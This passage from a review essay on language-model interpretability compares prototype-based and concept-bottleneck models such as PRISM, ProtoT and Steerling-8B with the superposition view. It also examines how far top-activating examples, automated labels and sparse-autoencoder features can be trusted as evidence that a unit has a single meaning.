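An entry in the co-usage matrix is large if two prototypes are often strongly active at the same positions. A prototype's degree is its total co-usage. In a model with 4,096 prototypes and no clustering, the top 5% of prototypes account for 94.6% of the total degree. With strong clustering, their share falls to 65.1%, and the matrix breaks up into blocks of prototypes that are mostly used with one another.

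Ley and colleagues describe the unclustered matrix as dominated by hubs, meaning prototypes that are used with nearly all the others. Such a prototype is close to the opposite of a concept hub, because it connects prototypes that may have little to do with each other. But high co-usage need not mean that a prototype has several meanings. A prototype for the ends of sentences would be used with almost every other prototype and still have only one meaning.

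The matrix also helps explain why clustering separates prototypes. The squared length of the leftover, |z − Σ aᵢ pᵢ|², contains the term 2aᵢaⱼ(pᵢ · pⱼ) for every pair of active prototypes. Training can therefore compensate for an error in one prototype by moving another, and the more often two prototypes are active together, the more their positions depend on each other. The clustering terms have no cross-terms because they sum matches between a single prototype and a single state, so they tie each prototype to its own neighbourhood.

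Ley and colleagues prove that, in the combined reconstruction and clustering terms, all of the dependence between prototypes comes from the co-usage matrix. The proof holds the choice of active prototypes and closest matches fixed, and it leaves out the prediction term, through which prototypes can also affect one another. In their measurements, stronger clustering reduces this dependence relative to the pull of each prototype's own neighbourhood.

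### Adding prototypes to a finished model

If ordinary training already produced well-separated groups of states, researchers could find them afterwards and skip the special training. Ley and colleagues tested this by attaching 1,024 prototypes to an ordinary TinyStories model and training the prototypes together with the output matrix. In some runs they also trained a small adapter that could reshape the final state. The rest of the model stayed fixed.

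The resulting models kept a good loss, between 1.227 and 1.249, but their prototypes stayed far from real states. Their best coverage was 0.473, compared with 0.987 for PRISM trained from scratch, and the average similarity between a token and its closest prototype was at most 0.317, compared with 0.869. Adding the clustering terms to the version without an adapter raised coverage only from 0.338 to 0.358. On this evidence, the whole model has to be trained for separation from the start.

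However, the coverage figure overstates the case, because with the rest of the model fixed, a prototype could reach perfect similarity by copying the state of one token. The prototypes did not do this, which must be due to how this training went. Perhaps the reconstruction term pulled them elsewhere. The similarity between tokens and their closest prototypes is more informative. Because 1,024 prototypes cannot copy every token, this similarity is high only if the states themselves fall into groups.

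Two other results suggest that training from scratch does change the states. Ley and colleagues used the similarity between two tokens' states to predict whether the tokens would share a prototype, with a score of 0.5 being no better than guessing and 1 being perfect. PRISM's states scored 0.718 at layer 10 of 12 and 0.939 at the end, compared with 0.296 and 0.597 for an ordinary model. This comparison favours PRISM, because the prototypes were PRISM's in both cases. The second test avoids this bias by training a separate SAE on each model's final states. Replacing the states with the SAE's approximations raised the loss by 0.262 in PRISM and by 0.470 in the ordinary model, so PRISM's states are easier to describe with a few features even when the features are not its own prototypes.

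### Larger models and what their prototypes contain

The largest PRISM models have 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, with 32 active at a time. Coverage stays between 0.943 and 0.997, so the clustering terms still work at this size. How much PRISM's perplexity exceeds an ordinary model's depends on the training text. After 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, PRISM's perplexity was 15.96 and the ordinary model's was 15.24, and the two had nearly the same average score on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. On a broader mix that included code and science, the perplexities were 17.90 and 15.50, and PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match what the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. The difference on the broader mix is 15%, about as large as the one between ProtoT and LLaMA.

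Ley and colleagues did not repeat the weighted-rank or overlap tests on these models, so the best evidence that clustering makes prototypes more specific comes from children's stories. They did test whether adjusting the prototypes of a 1.6-billion-parameter model could usefully control its behavior. They fitted a small set of corrections that turn active prototypes up or down for a given task, leaving the model itself unchanged. This raised the average score on four multiple-choice tests by 2.72 points, compared with 0.32 for the same method with SAE features. About half of that advantage came from a single set of easy science questions, and the SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used to train PRISM's prototypes. They also suppressed groups of prototypes to reduce unwanted output.

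In *PRISM*, an earlier account of the project, Ley and Adebayo (2025) used machine labels to sort the 16,384 prototypes of a 1.6-billion-parameter model into categories. About 35% deal with morphology, the pieces that make up words, and about 20% with grammatical structure. Numbers and expressions of time account for 6%, and stock phrases and web addresses for 5%. Only about 29% concern subject matter or names, including medicine and biology (7%), institutions and civic life (6%), science and technology (5%) and named entities (5%).

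Even if the labels are right, more than half of these prototypes are therefore not concept hubs in the sense claimed for ProtoT. A unit that handles word endings may have exactly one role, but that role isn't tied to any subject. Some of the topical units are also narrower than their labels suggest. One prototype labelled "place-name completion" is active after "San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". It helps to finish the name, but that does not mean it stores facts about these cities.

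The clustering terms cannot correct this, because they reward tight groups of any kind. Word endings and fixed phrases are common in text and easy to predict, so they make good clusters. To get units for particular concepts, designers have to tell the model which concepts they want.

### Concepts named in advance

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model trained for separation. It has 8 billion parameters and fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. Before training it, they used other language models to build a library of over 33,000 concepts and to mark where each one occurs in the training text. Each mark covers a short passage, typically about 150 tokens on ordinary web pages.

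Just before the output, Steerling splits its state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts in the library. The second, û, is a similar sum for unnamed concepts, which the model finds for itself. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Whatever remains is the leftover, ε. As in PRISM, each concept adds a separate amount to every token's score. During training, the model sometimes discards part of ε at random so that it learns not to depend on the leftover.

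A named concept gets its meaning from the marked passages. Steerling estimates at each token how likely the concept is to be present, then combines the estimates for the passage:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

If three tokens each have an estimate of 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Training penalises the difference between this result and the mark. A second loss term trains the unnamed part to predict what remains of h after subtracting the correct named concepts, and a third discourages the named and unnamed parts from carrying the same information.

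A unit named in advance for one concept may still carry information about others. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and give the example of a "sports" unit that also holds information about gender. The model could still accurately predict the effect of turning that unit up or down, even though the unit's name describes only part of its content. To limit leakage, they replace the model's own estimates with the correct values for much of pretraining, so that the prediction objective has less chance to add extra information to the units.

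The unnamed concepts weaken the claim further. On average, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of Steerling's token scores, and the leftover accounts for the rest. Because this figure combines the two kinds of concept, it does not show how much of a prediction comes from the named ones. As with ProtoT's prototypes, somebody has to work out afterwards what the unnamed concepts stand for.

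Steerling also shows that training a model to detect concepts in text does not automatically make it possible to steer the model with them. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal states. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they pushed. They attribute this to the lack of such steering during training, so they added a short phase that included it. The average score for how clearly the intended concept appeared in the text then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, although the later training also changed in other ways. In a smaller test that isolated the steering phase, the score rose only from 1.21 to 1.24, while text quality improved more.

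### Does disentanglement grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues report that their models become more disentangled as they get larger and train for longer. If this also held for individual units, ProtoT's small size would be a reason for optimism. But their measure, the independence loss, compares the named part as a whole with the unnamed part as a whole:

independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d² (N − 1))

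Φ holds the named part k̂ for N tokens, with its average subtracted, and Ψ does the same for the unnamed part û. Both have d numbers per token. The formula adds up the squared products of every number in one part with every number in the other, and a result of zero means the two parts have no linear relationship.

A model could reach zero and still have a "women" unit that responds to dates, or two named units that always activate together, because both problems occur within the named part. The value also falls if the vectors get shorter, because the formula does not adjust for length. Training penalises this same quantity, so a low value mostly shows that the penalty worked.

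The trend itself is uncertain. The independence loss fell as computing power increased by three orders of magnitude, in both left-to-right models and models like Steerling. But the concept library was the same size in every model, so it took up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling-8B. Some of the improvement may come from larger models having enough parameters outside the library.

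Madsen and colleagues extended the trend in two ways to predict Steerling-8B's result, which was 1.55. A curve based only on computing power predicted 2.16, so the model did better than expected. A second curve, which treated model size and the amount of training text separately, predicted 0.62, so the model did much worse than that prediction. The second curve had fitted the smaller models better, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 75% for the first.

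The loss stayed low for most of Steerling-8B's main training run, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two changes in the training schedule: the model had to fill in text with more of the tokens hidden, and it relied more on its own estimates of which concepts were present. The loss was 1.91 at the end of the run, and later training with a revised penalty lowered it to 1.55. More training therefore does not reliably increase separation, even when separation is one of the goals.

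Measures of individual concepts give more modest results. They suggest that scale does not blur the named concepts, but they do not show that it makes each unit purer. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier report on the same kind of model, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) measured how much of a concept's effect falls on its ten most favoured tokens. This share and the accuracy with which the models detected concepts both stayed about the same across three model sizes. In the later work, a language model rated how well each concept's favoured tokens fit its name, from 1 to 5. The average rating improved mainly with more training text and reached 3.77 in Steerling-8B.

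### Sparsity without a separation goal

Limiting how many units can be active may help separate concepts even without training for separation. Mixture-of-experts models replace each large feed-forward part with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Designers usually do this to save computation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared such models with dense ones, which use all their feed-forward neurons for every token, within the OLMo family of language models. It tested how well one can detect a concept from the activations of k neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, one neuron should detect it poorly and adding more should help a lot.

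*The Expert Strikes Back* reports that single neurons in the experts often detected concepts almost perfectly, whereas single neurons in dense models did poorly. The gap was largest when the probe used only one neuron (k = 1). The paper concludes that sparse routing makes models more likely to give concepts their own neurons.

This supports the emphasis on sparsity, as do PRISM's better results when fewer prototypes can be active. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that separation has to be an explicit goal, because here separation seems to come from how the model routes tokens. Some designers still aim for separation. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) cites Monet, a 2025 "mixture of monosemantic experts", meaning experts with a single concept each.

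The detection test also has a limit, because a neuron that reliably picks out passages about women in a test set may respond to other things that the set does not include. High accuracy at k = 1 is therefore better evidence that a concept is concentrated in one unit than that the unit has only one theme. The result also concerns neurons inside the experts, and an expert as a whole can cover many concepts. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, also from 2026, states the opposing position in its title, that single meanings belong to the routes tokens take through several experts.

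## The case that concepts are spread over many units

In both views so far, a single memory unit can hold a concept, though the views differ on what that requires. The third view is that a model has too few units for this and spreads each concept over several of them. If this is right, a prototype has one clear theme only by luck, and better labels won't reveal one in the others.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

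The theory behind this view is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network receives a list x with one number per concept, where zero means that the concept is absent. It squeezes the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one concept. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the bias b contains a learned number for each concept. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important concepts.

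Suppose that five concepts have to share two dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but five can point to the corners of a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two steps apart. If only the first concept is present, at a strength of 1, the network reads off these five values:

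1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two false positives. The bias also lowers the correct value to 0.69, which slightly longer vectors can bring back to 1. The trained networks likewise had a slight negative bias and longer vectors to compensate. However, a bias of −0.31 also removes any concept present at a strength of only 0.3.

The arrangement can fail badly when two concepts occur together. Suppose the first direction represents volcanoes, the second chess and the third tax law. A text about volcanoes and tax law gives 0.19 for each of those subjects, 0.62 for chess and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. The bias then removes every concept except chess, which does not appear in the text.

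This risk is worth taking when concepts are rare. If each of the five concepts appears in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only 2.3% of texts. A network that gave two of the concepts their own dimensions would keep those two separate, but it could not represent the other three, and at least one of them appears in 14% of texts.

Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained a network on five concepts of different importance. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Sharing never helps in a network without ReLU or a similar step, because nothing filters out the false readings. In ProtoT, the feed-forward part after each mixer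 could do this filtering.

### What superposition predicts for prototypes

Frequent concepts should get more room than rare ones. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five equally important concepts more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes more generally that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. In ProtoT, prototypes with a single clear theme should therefore mostly stand for common subjects, and rare subjects should appear in mixed prototypes. If clear prototypes were just as common for rare subjects, that would count against the theory.

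Elhage and colleagues also explain that asking what a single unit stands for makes sense only if the model's design treats that unit differently from an arbitrary direction. A feed-forward neuron qualifies because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. ProtoT's prototypes qualify too, since each has its own gate weights and its own decay. The 256 numbers inside a channel don't, at least from the third layer on, where no convolution acts on them. If one rotated the contents of every channel and undid the rotation in the map U, the model's predictions would not change. So one can reasonably ask what prototype 7 stands for, but not what the seventeenth number in its channel stands for, because any concept inside a channel has to be a direction.

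The toy networks don't show how far real models work this way, as their designers stress. Mixed units can also arise by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity, according to work cited in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). If this happens in ProtoT, some mixed prototypes might be avoidable without adding more prototypes.

### Counting ProtoT's prototypes

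ProtoT has a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens and 384 prototypes, so an even split would give each prototype about 42 tokens. But every layer routes every token through its own 32 prototypes, so an even split within a layer would give each one 500. These figures don't count concepts that need several words, such as "New Zealand", or the separate meanings of words that have more than one.

Defenders of ProtoT can reply that the model combines a few broad hubs. There are 35,960 ways to choose four prototypes out of 32, more than twice the number of tokens in the vocabulary. "New Zealand" might write into channels for countries, islands, the British Empire and sport, and no other subject would use exactly that mixture. The write gate can also vary the proportions in the mixture, which allows still more combinations. This reply fits the finding that extra prototypes barely improve ProtoT's predictions.

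The reply is a good defence of the model's capacity, but it implies that a narrow concept does not have its own hub. "New Zealand" would then be represented by a combination of units, which is the third view. Yordanov and colleagues do report a "New Zealand" prototype, as well as one for "mental" and several for "COVID", but some of their descriptions suggest broader themes than these short names. Their "mental" prototype responds to mental health and communication, and they describe the "COVID" prototypes as holding knowledge about pandemics or disease. A simple check would be to measure how strongly the "New Zealand" prototype responds to texts about Australia and Fiji. A strong response would indicate a broad hub, and a weak one would be evidence that ProtoT uses one of a layer's 32 prototypes for a single country.

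### Feed-forward layers as memories

Researchers met the same problem earlier in ordinary transformers. In 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues described a neural memory that compares an input with a set of keys, turns the similarities into weights with softmax and returns a weighted sum of stored values. In 2019, they pointed out that feed-forward layers have a similar structure. Geva and colleagues then studied what these memories contain. They noted, as the main difference, that a feed-forward layer uses ReLU or a similar function instead of softmax, so the weights on its units don't have to sum to a fixed total. ProtoT's gates use softmax, as the 2015 memory did.

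"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of ten random keys per layer, an annotator read the 25 pieces of training text that activated the key most and wrote down every pattern found in at least three of them. Every key had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6, which counts against one theme per unit. The patterns covered only 65% to 80% of the texts, even though these were the keys' strongest examples. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial, such as a shared last word, and topics became more common from layer 10 on.

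Geva and colleagues also tested whether single memories determine what a layer predicts. They converted each memory's value into scores for the vocabulary, then compared its top-scoring token with the whole layer's on 4,000 pieces of text. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from that of every memory in it. The prediction came from the sum of hundreds of active memories.

This is good evidence that predictions are spread out, but weaker evidence that concepts are. A layer could have one unit for "women" and another for "sport" and still predict a word that neither favours alone, such as "netball". PRISM's prototypes also add up in this way. To show that the concept of women has no unit of its own, researchers have to test for the concept as well as the next word.

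### Are directions easier to read than neurons?

If superposition is the main reason neurons are hard to interpret, then SAE features, which can point in any direction, should be much easier to interpret. Ye and colleagues tested this with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs, on five models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They treated each feed-forward neuron as if it were an SAE feature. In one variant, they kept only the ten most active neurons at each token to match the sparsity of an SAE. They also ran the tests on untrained models with random parameters.

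The table shows two of the tests for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the label score, a language model describes what activates a unit and then uses the description to predict where else the unit will be active. The detection score is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a known property, such as sentiment, from the units' activations.

| Units | Label score, Gemma | Label score, Llama | Detection, Gemma | Detection, Llama |
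|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Untrained model | 0.679 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.837 |

SAE features score slightly higher in every column, but by less than the reported uncertainty. However, an untrained model also achieves most of each score. On Gemma's label score, SAE features beat the untrained model by 0.103, while ordinary neurons beat it by only 0.031. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes most of the gap between SAE features and neurons, which suggests that the weak activity of many other neurons makes a neuron hard to describe.

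The model still depends on that weak activity. The ten strongest neurons, which are also the easiest to describe, account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama. With these neurons alone, detection falls slightly below that of an untrained model. This is the strongest evidence for the third view in the comparison.

One of the researchers looked at 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features, reading the ten texts that activated each one most strongly, and found few concepts in either group. Of the neurons, 8 stood for a concept, 6 for something superficial such as a particular word, and 36 for nothing recognisable. For the SAE features, the numbers were 9, 6 and 35. The researcher did not know which units were neurons but could often recognise them by their low, uneven activations, so the comparison was not completely blind.

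Ye and colleagues also matched the 9,216 neurons in a layer of Gemma with the 16,384 features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate that layer. Only 527 pairs pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9, and 41% of the neurons matched no feature with a cosine above 0.3. Of 50 closely matched pairs, 16 stood for concepts, compared with 8 of 50 neurons without a counterpart. A minority of neurons seem to line up with directions that a very different method also finds, and these neurons are more likely to be readable. This favours a mixed picture in which some concepts have a unit but many don't.

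### A scattered group for rare tokens

If single units are too small, the right thing to study might be a group of them. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for such a group among the neurons in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured how much the model's loss on rare tokens changed. They defined rare tokens as the bottom 15% by frequency, after removing the very rarest because these behaved erratically.

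About 1% of neurons had far more influence on rare tokens than the trend among the others would predict. No such group appeared for common tokens. The influential neurons also tended to act together. Liu and colleagues needed 0.72 to 0.81 dimensions per neuron to capture 95% of the variation in a group's activity, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for random neurons. This coordination is modest, since a group that acted as one unit would need only one dimension in total.

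The claim that the group is scattered has weaker support. Neurons in a layer have no meaningful positions, so "scattered" here means that they don't form tight clusters of neurons whose activities predict one another. Liu and colleagues measured this with a modularity score, which is higher when a network divides into separate clusters. The rare-token neurons scored between 0.27 and 0.39, and random neurons between 0.15 and 0.19. The difference was statistically significant in only one of five models, and they conclude that there is no consistent clustering. But the rare-token neurons scored higher in all five, so the safer conclusion is that the test was inconclusive.

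They also found no dedicated route into the group. Attention heads are the parts of the attention mechanism that each move information in their own way. Removing one head affected the group about as much as removing a random head, while removing all the heads in a layer cut the group's activity by 45% to 50%. Ordinary transformers thus seem to do this task without dedicated routes. This is only weak evidence about ProtoT, whose design gives each prototype a separate channel whether or not the model would have developed one.

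"Rare tokens" is also a category defined by frequency. A group of units that helps with rare words in general isn't a concept hub for "volcano", any more than a prototype for punctuation would be.

### Groups of features that steer an answer

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found groups of SAE features with nameable themes. They ran short questions through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the question had a correlation above 0.9, and dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each set of features that remained connected formed a group.

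For the question "What is the capital of China?", Deng and colleagues found one group that represented "China" and another that represented "capital city". Before any change, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When they set the China group to zero, the most likely answers were other capitals, led by Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. When they removed the China group and strengthened a Nigeria group, the model answered "Abuja". They could also replace "capital city" with "language", and making both replacements produced "English".

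The table gives the average share of attempts that produced the intended answer, on questions worded differently from those used to find the groups.

| What changed | Facts about countries | Translations | Changes to verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The results for countries are impressive, and the last row shows that groups can combine sensibly. On verbs, however, the method almost never got the model to switch to giving a synonym or an antonym. Deng and colleagues also chose the country groups partly by which removals gave sensible results, and they merged several groups for the other two tasks. The success rates therefore show that suitable groups exist, but they don't show that every group the method finds has a clear role.

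It is less clear that these groups show a concept spread over many units. All the links run between neighbouring layers, and the residual stream carries much of its content forward unchanged. Each layer has a separate SAE, so a chain of "China" features may largely be the same direction found again at each layer. Within a layer, the concept could still have a single feature. Deng and colleagues report that groups capture concepts more completely than single features, which fits the third view. But a group of copies would have the same advantage, because removing one copy leaves the others.

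Their work also suggests that feature labels can be unreliable. None of the groups they found for questions about Spain included a feature whose published description mentioned Spain, and some groups for "beautiful" included features described as about Scotland.

### Atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, keep the idea of a basic unit but define it by geometry. A set of atoms must rebuild the model's internal states accurately, use only a few atoms for each state and have directions that barely overlap. A result from the mathematics of sparse signals connects the last two conditions:

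μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

Here K is the largest number of atoms active at once, and μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms, ignoring its sign. If the inequality holds, no other combination of K or fewer atoms can produce the same state. The overlap must be below 0.33 for two active atoms and below 0.053 for ten. The pentagon has an overlap of 0.81, so it works for one concept at a time but not for two, as we saw when volcanoes plus tax law gave exactly the same vector as a weaker activation of chess.

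Hu and colleagues score faithfulness as the share of the variation that the units reproduce. They define stability as the largest quantile of the overlaps and activity counts at which the inequality still holds. They measure overlap after correcting for a direction that all of a model's states tend to share. The averages below come from the layers of Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B.

| Units | Faithfulness | Stability |
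|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| SAE features | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Neurons are perfectly faithful because they are the model's own parts, but so many are active together that their combinations are ambiguous. SAE features do moderately well on one measure and poorly on the other, and they split and merge when the dictionary size changes. Atoms score almost perfectly on both measures. In ratings by GPT-5.2, which were checked manually, atoms were also more likely than neurons or SAE features to have a single meaning.

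This result is less surprising given the data used to find the atoms. Hu and colleagues trained a type of SAE on the states for about 20,000 names of people, places and other entities. They report that the method works only if the dictionary is large enough for the amount of data, and they used about 37,000 atoms for Gemma2-2B. If each name supplies one state per layer, there are more atoms than states. A dictionary could then reach near-perfect scores by giving many names their own atom, since an atom that responds to only one name has a single meaning almost by definition. A stricter test would apply the same atoms, unchanged, to ordinary text not used in training.

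### Parameter, direction or group

The third view differs from the first in where it locates a concept. Yordanov and colleagues look for a concept in a parameter, a vector that the designers set aside before training and can identify afterwards. Under superposition, a concept lies in a direction, which need not match any parameter. Liu and Deng and their colleagues locate it in a group of units.

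A prototype is also a direction, since the write gate measures how far a token's vector points the same way. Someone who holds the first view can therefore accept much of superposition and add that training turns the prototypes towards the directions that matter. But each layer has only 32 prototypes, in a 512-dimensional space that may hold thousands of concept directions. If it does, a prototype will respond somewhat to every concept whose direction overlaps with its own, and its top-activating examples may show only the concept with the largest overlap.

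ProtoT adds its channels together when it reads them, which is another reason to look at directions. Even if "women" and "volcanoes" have separate channels before this step, later parts of the model can distinguish them only if the two channels hold different directions.

Groups have the opposite weakness. With enough units to choose from, some group will match almost any concept, which makes the third view hard to refute. The view is meaningful only if researchers fix the rule for forming groups in advance and then show that the groups do better than the best single unit. On ProtoT, researchers could try to detect passages about women from the write weights of one prototype, then of five, then of all 384. If one prototype does as well as all 384, the first view is right about "women". If accuracy keeps rising as prototypes are added, the concept is spread out, even if the best prototype's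 examples look clear.

Overlapping directions also make it harder to explain a whole model, because they create apparent connections between unrelated concepts. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability research, suggests that a full explanation of a model may depend on whether researchers can ignore these connections.

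## Whether top-ranked examples and machine labels show a single meaning

To label each ProtoT prototype, Yordanov and colleagues add up its write weights in each passage of their validation text, keep the ten passages with the highest totals, and pick out the tokens with the highest weights in each. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, then names the main theme and scores how clearly it stands out. If all ten passages are about women, the prototype is labeled "women". But the claim that prototypes are separate concept hubs concerns everything they respond to, and ten passages are a very small part of that.

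### What the top of a ranking leaves out

The validation set has 18,015 documents, so if each supplies one passage, the top ten make up about 0.06% of the passages. If 20 passages about women each give a prototype a total write weight of 5, and 2,000 passages full of dates each give it 3, the top ten will all be about women. But the passages full of dates supply 6,000 of the 6,100 units of weight, so a label based on the top ten would have nothing to do with about 98% of what enters the channel.

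This problem is worse for ProtoT than for a feed-forward layer, because every token writes at least a little into every channel.

A unit's theme can also change with how strongly it activates. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one such unit in an image model. Images that activate it moderately show a green court with line markings, often without a ball. The images that activate it most strongly all show a tennis ball, against more varied backgrounds. Someone who saw only the strongest images would call it a "tennis ball" unit and miss the court.

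*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes the same difficulty in language models, where a unit's label depends on which of its patterns happens to appear in the top examples. In an extreme case from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an SAE feature labeled as about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Labels based on top-ranked examples can also fit lower-ranked ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recomputed its label scores on randomly chosen pieces of text and concluded that the high scores did not depend on using the strongest examples. Yordanov and colleagues did not run this check on ProtoT.

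### The same neuron in different texts

The choice of texts can change a unit's apparent meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. On the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to events with exact dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, the sentences it responded to most strongly were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each collection suggests a clear label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

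To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the ten top-scoring sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the model's internal space. They also made 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two people read each set without knowing whether it was top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

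Random directions therefore looked as meaningful as neurons, although training gave them no special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a theme. Each collection of texts also occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so a different collection puts different neighbours at the top of the ranking. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections.

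In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

ProtoT's prototypes differ from random directions because the model uses them to route information. But Yordanov and colleagues ranked texts only from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and most of the passages they print look like page openings. GPT-5.1 labelled one prototype in layer 5 "educational or expository texts presenting facts, questions, or explanations", which would fit much of the collection. It gave this prototype a disentanglement score of only 4 out of 10, so the score did reflect the weak theme.

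### Labels for untrained networks

If random directions can look meaningful, the units of an untrained network might too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' parameters with random numbers of similar size and trained new SAEs on the randomised models. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and used the labels to predict where the features were active.

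In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This fits the high label scores that Ye and colleagues found for untrained models.

A random network can score well because it still responds differently to different words. If a feature responds only to the word "volcano", it is easy to label, even if the model has learned nothing about volcanoes. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

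An SAE can also get high label scores when part of it is never trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze some parts of its SAEs at random values throughout training. When it froze the part that decides when each feature is active, about 30% of features still had label scores above 0.7.

Two findings suggest that ProtoT would do better than an untrained version of itself. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in small models, and ProtoT is small. Yordanov and colleagues report that prototypes in deeper layers depend less on the identity of individual tokens, a trend that the random networks lacked. But Yordanov and colleagues used their judge only on trained models, so the size of ProtoT's advantage is unknown.

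### Matches that people cannot see

Even when a unit's examples clearly share a theme, the unit may be responding to something else they have in common. The best evidence comes from ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes and shows the closest matches as its explanation. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested it on photographs of birds.

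In one experiment, researchers took a prototype that matched a bird's head and made tiny changes to the pixels on the bird's stomach. People could not see the changes, but the prototype now matched the stomach. The model still identified the species correctly in every altered picture, so its accuracy did not reveal that the explanation no longer made sense.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in a picture, to the images of 100 of the 200 species, then trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. Prototypes for those species matched compressed test images well but matched the uncompressed originals much less, although the two look almost the same to people. The model had partly learned to recognise the compression, but the matches it displayed did not reveal this. The same thing could easily happen by accident if a dataset combines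 pictures from several sources.

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution about prototype models but do not reject them. Training on altered images made the prototypes more stable but reduced the models' accuracy somewhat. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) build on these tests in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, which applies 22 measures to three models. One is how much the matches change when brightness, colour, noise and compression change together. They conclude that prototype models are not yet reliable enough to support human decisions, citing studies in which people struggled to guess the models' predictions from their explanations.

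In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address a related ambiguity. If a prototype's only example is a patch of blue feathers, people can't tell whether the prototype stands for the colour or the shape. Their method therefore shows several patches for each prototype, so people can look for what the patches share.

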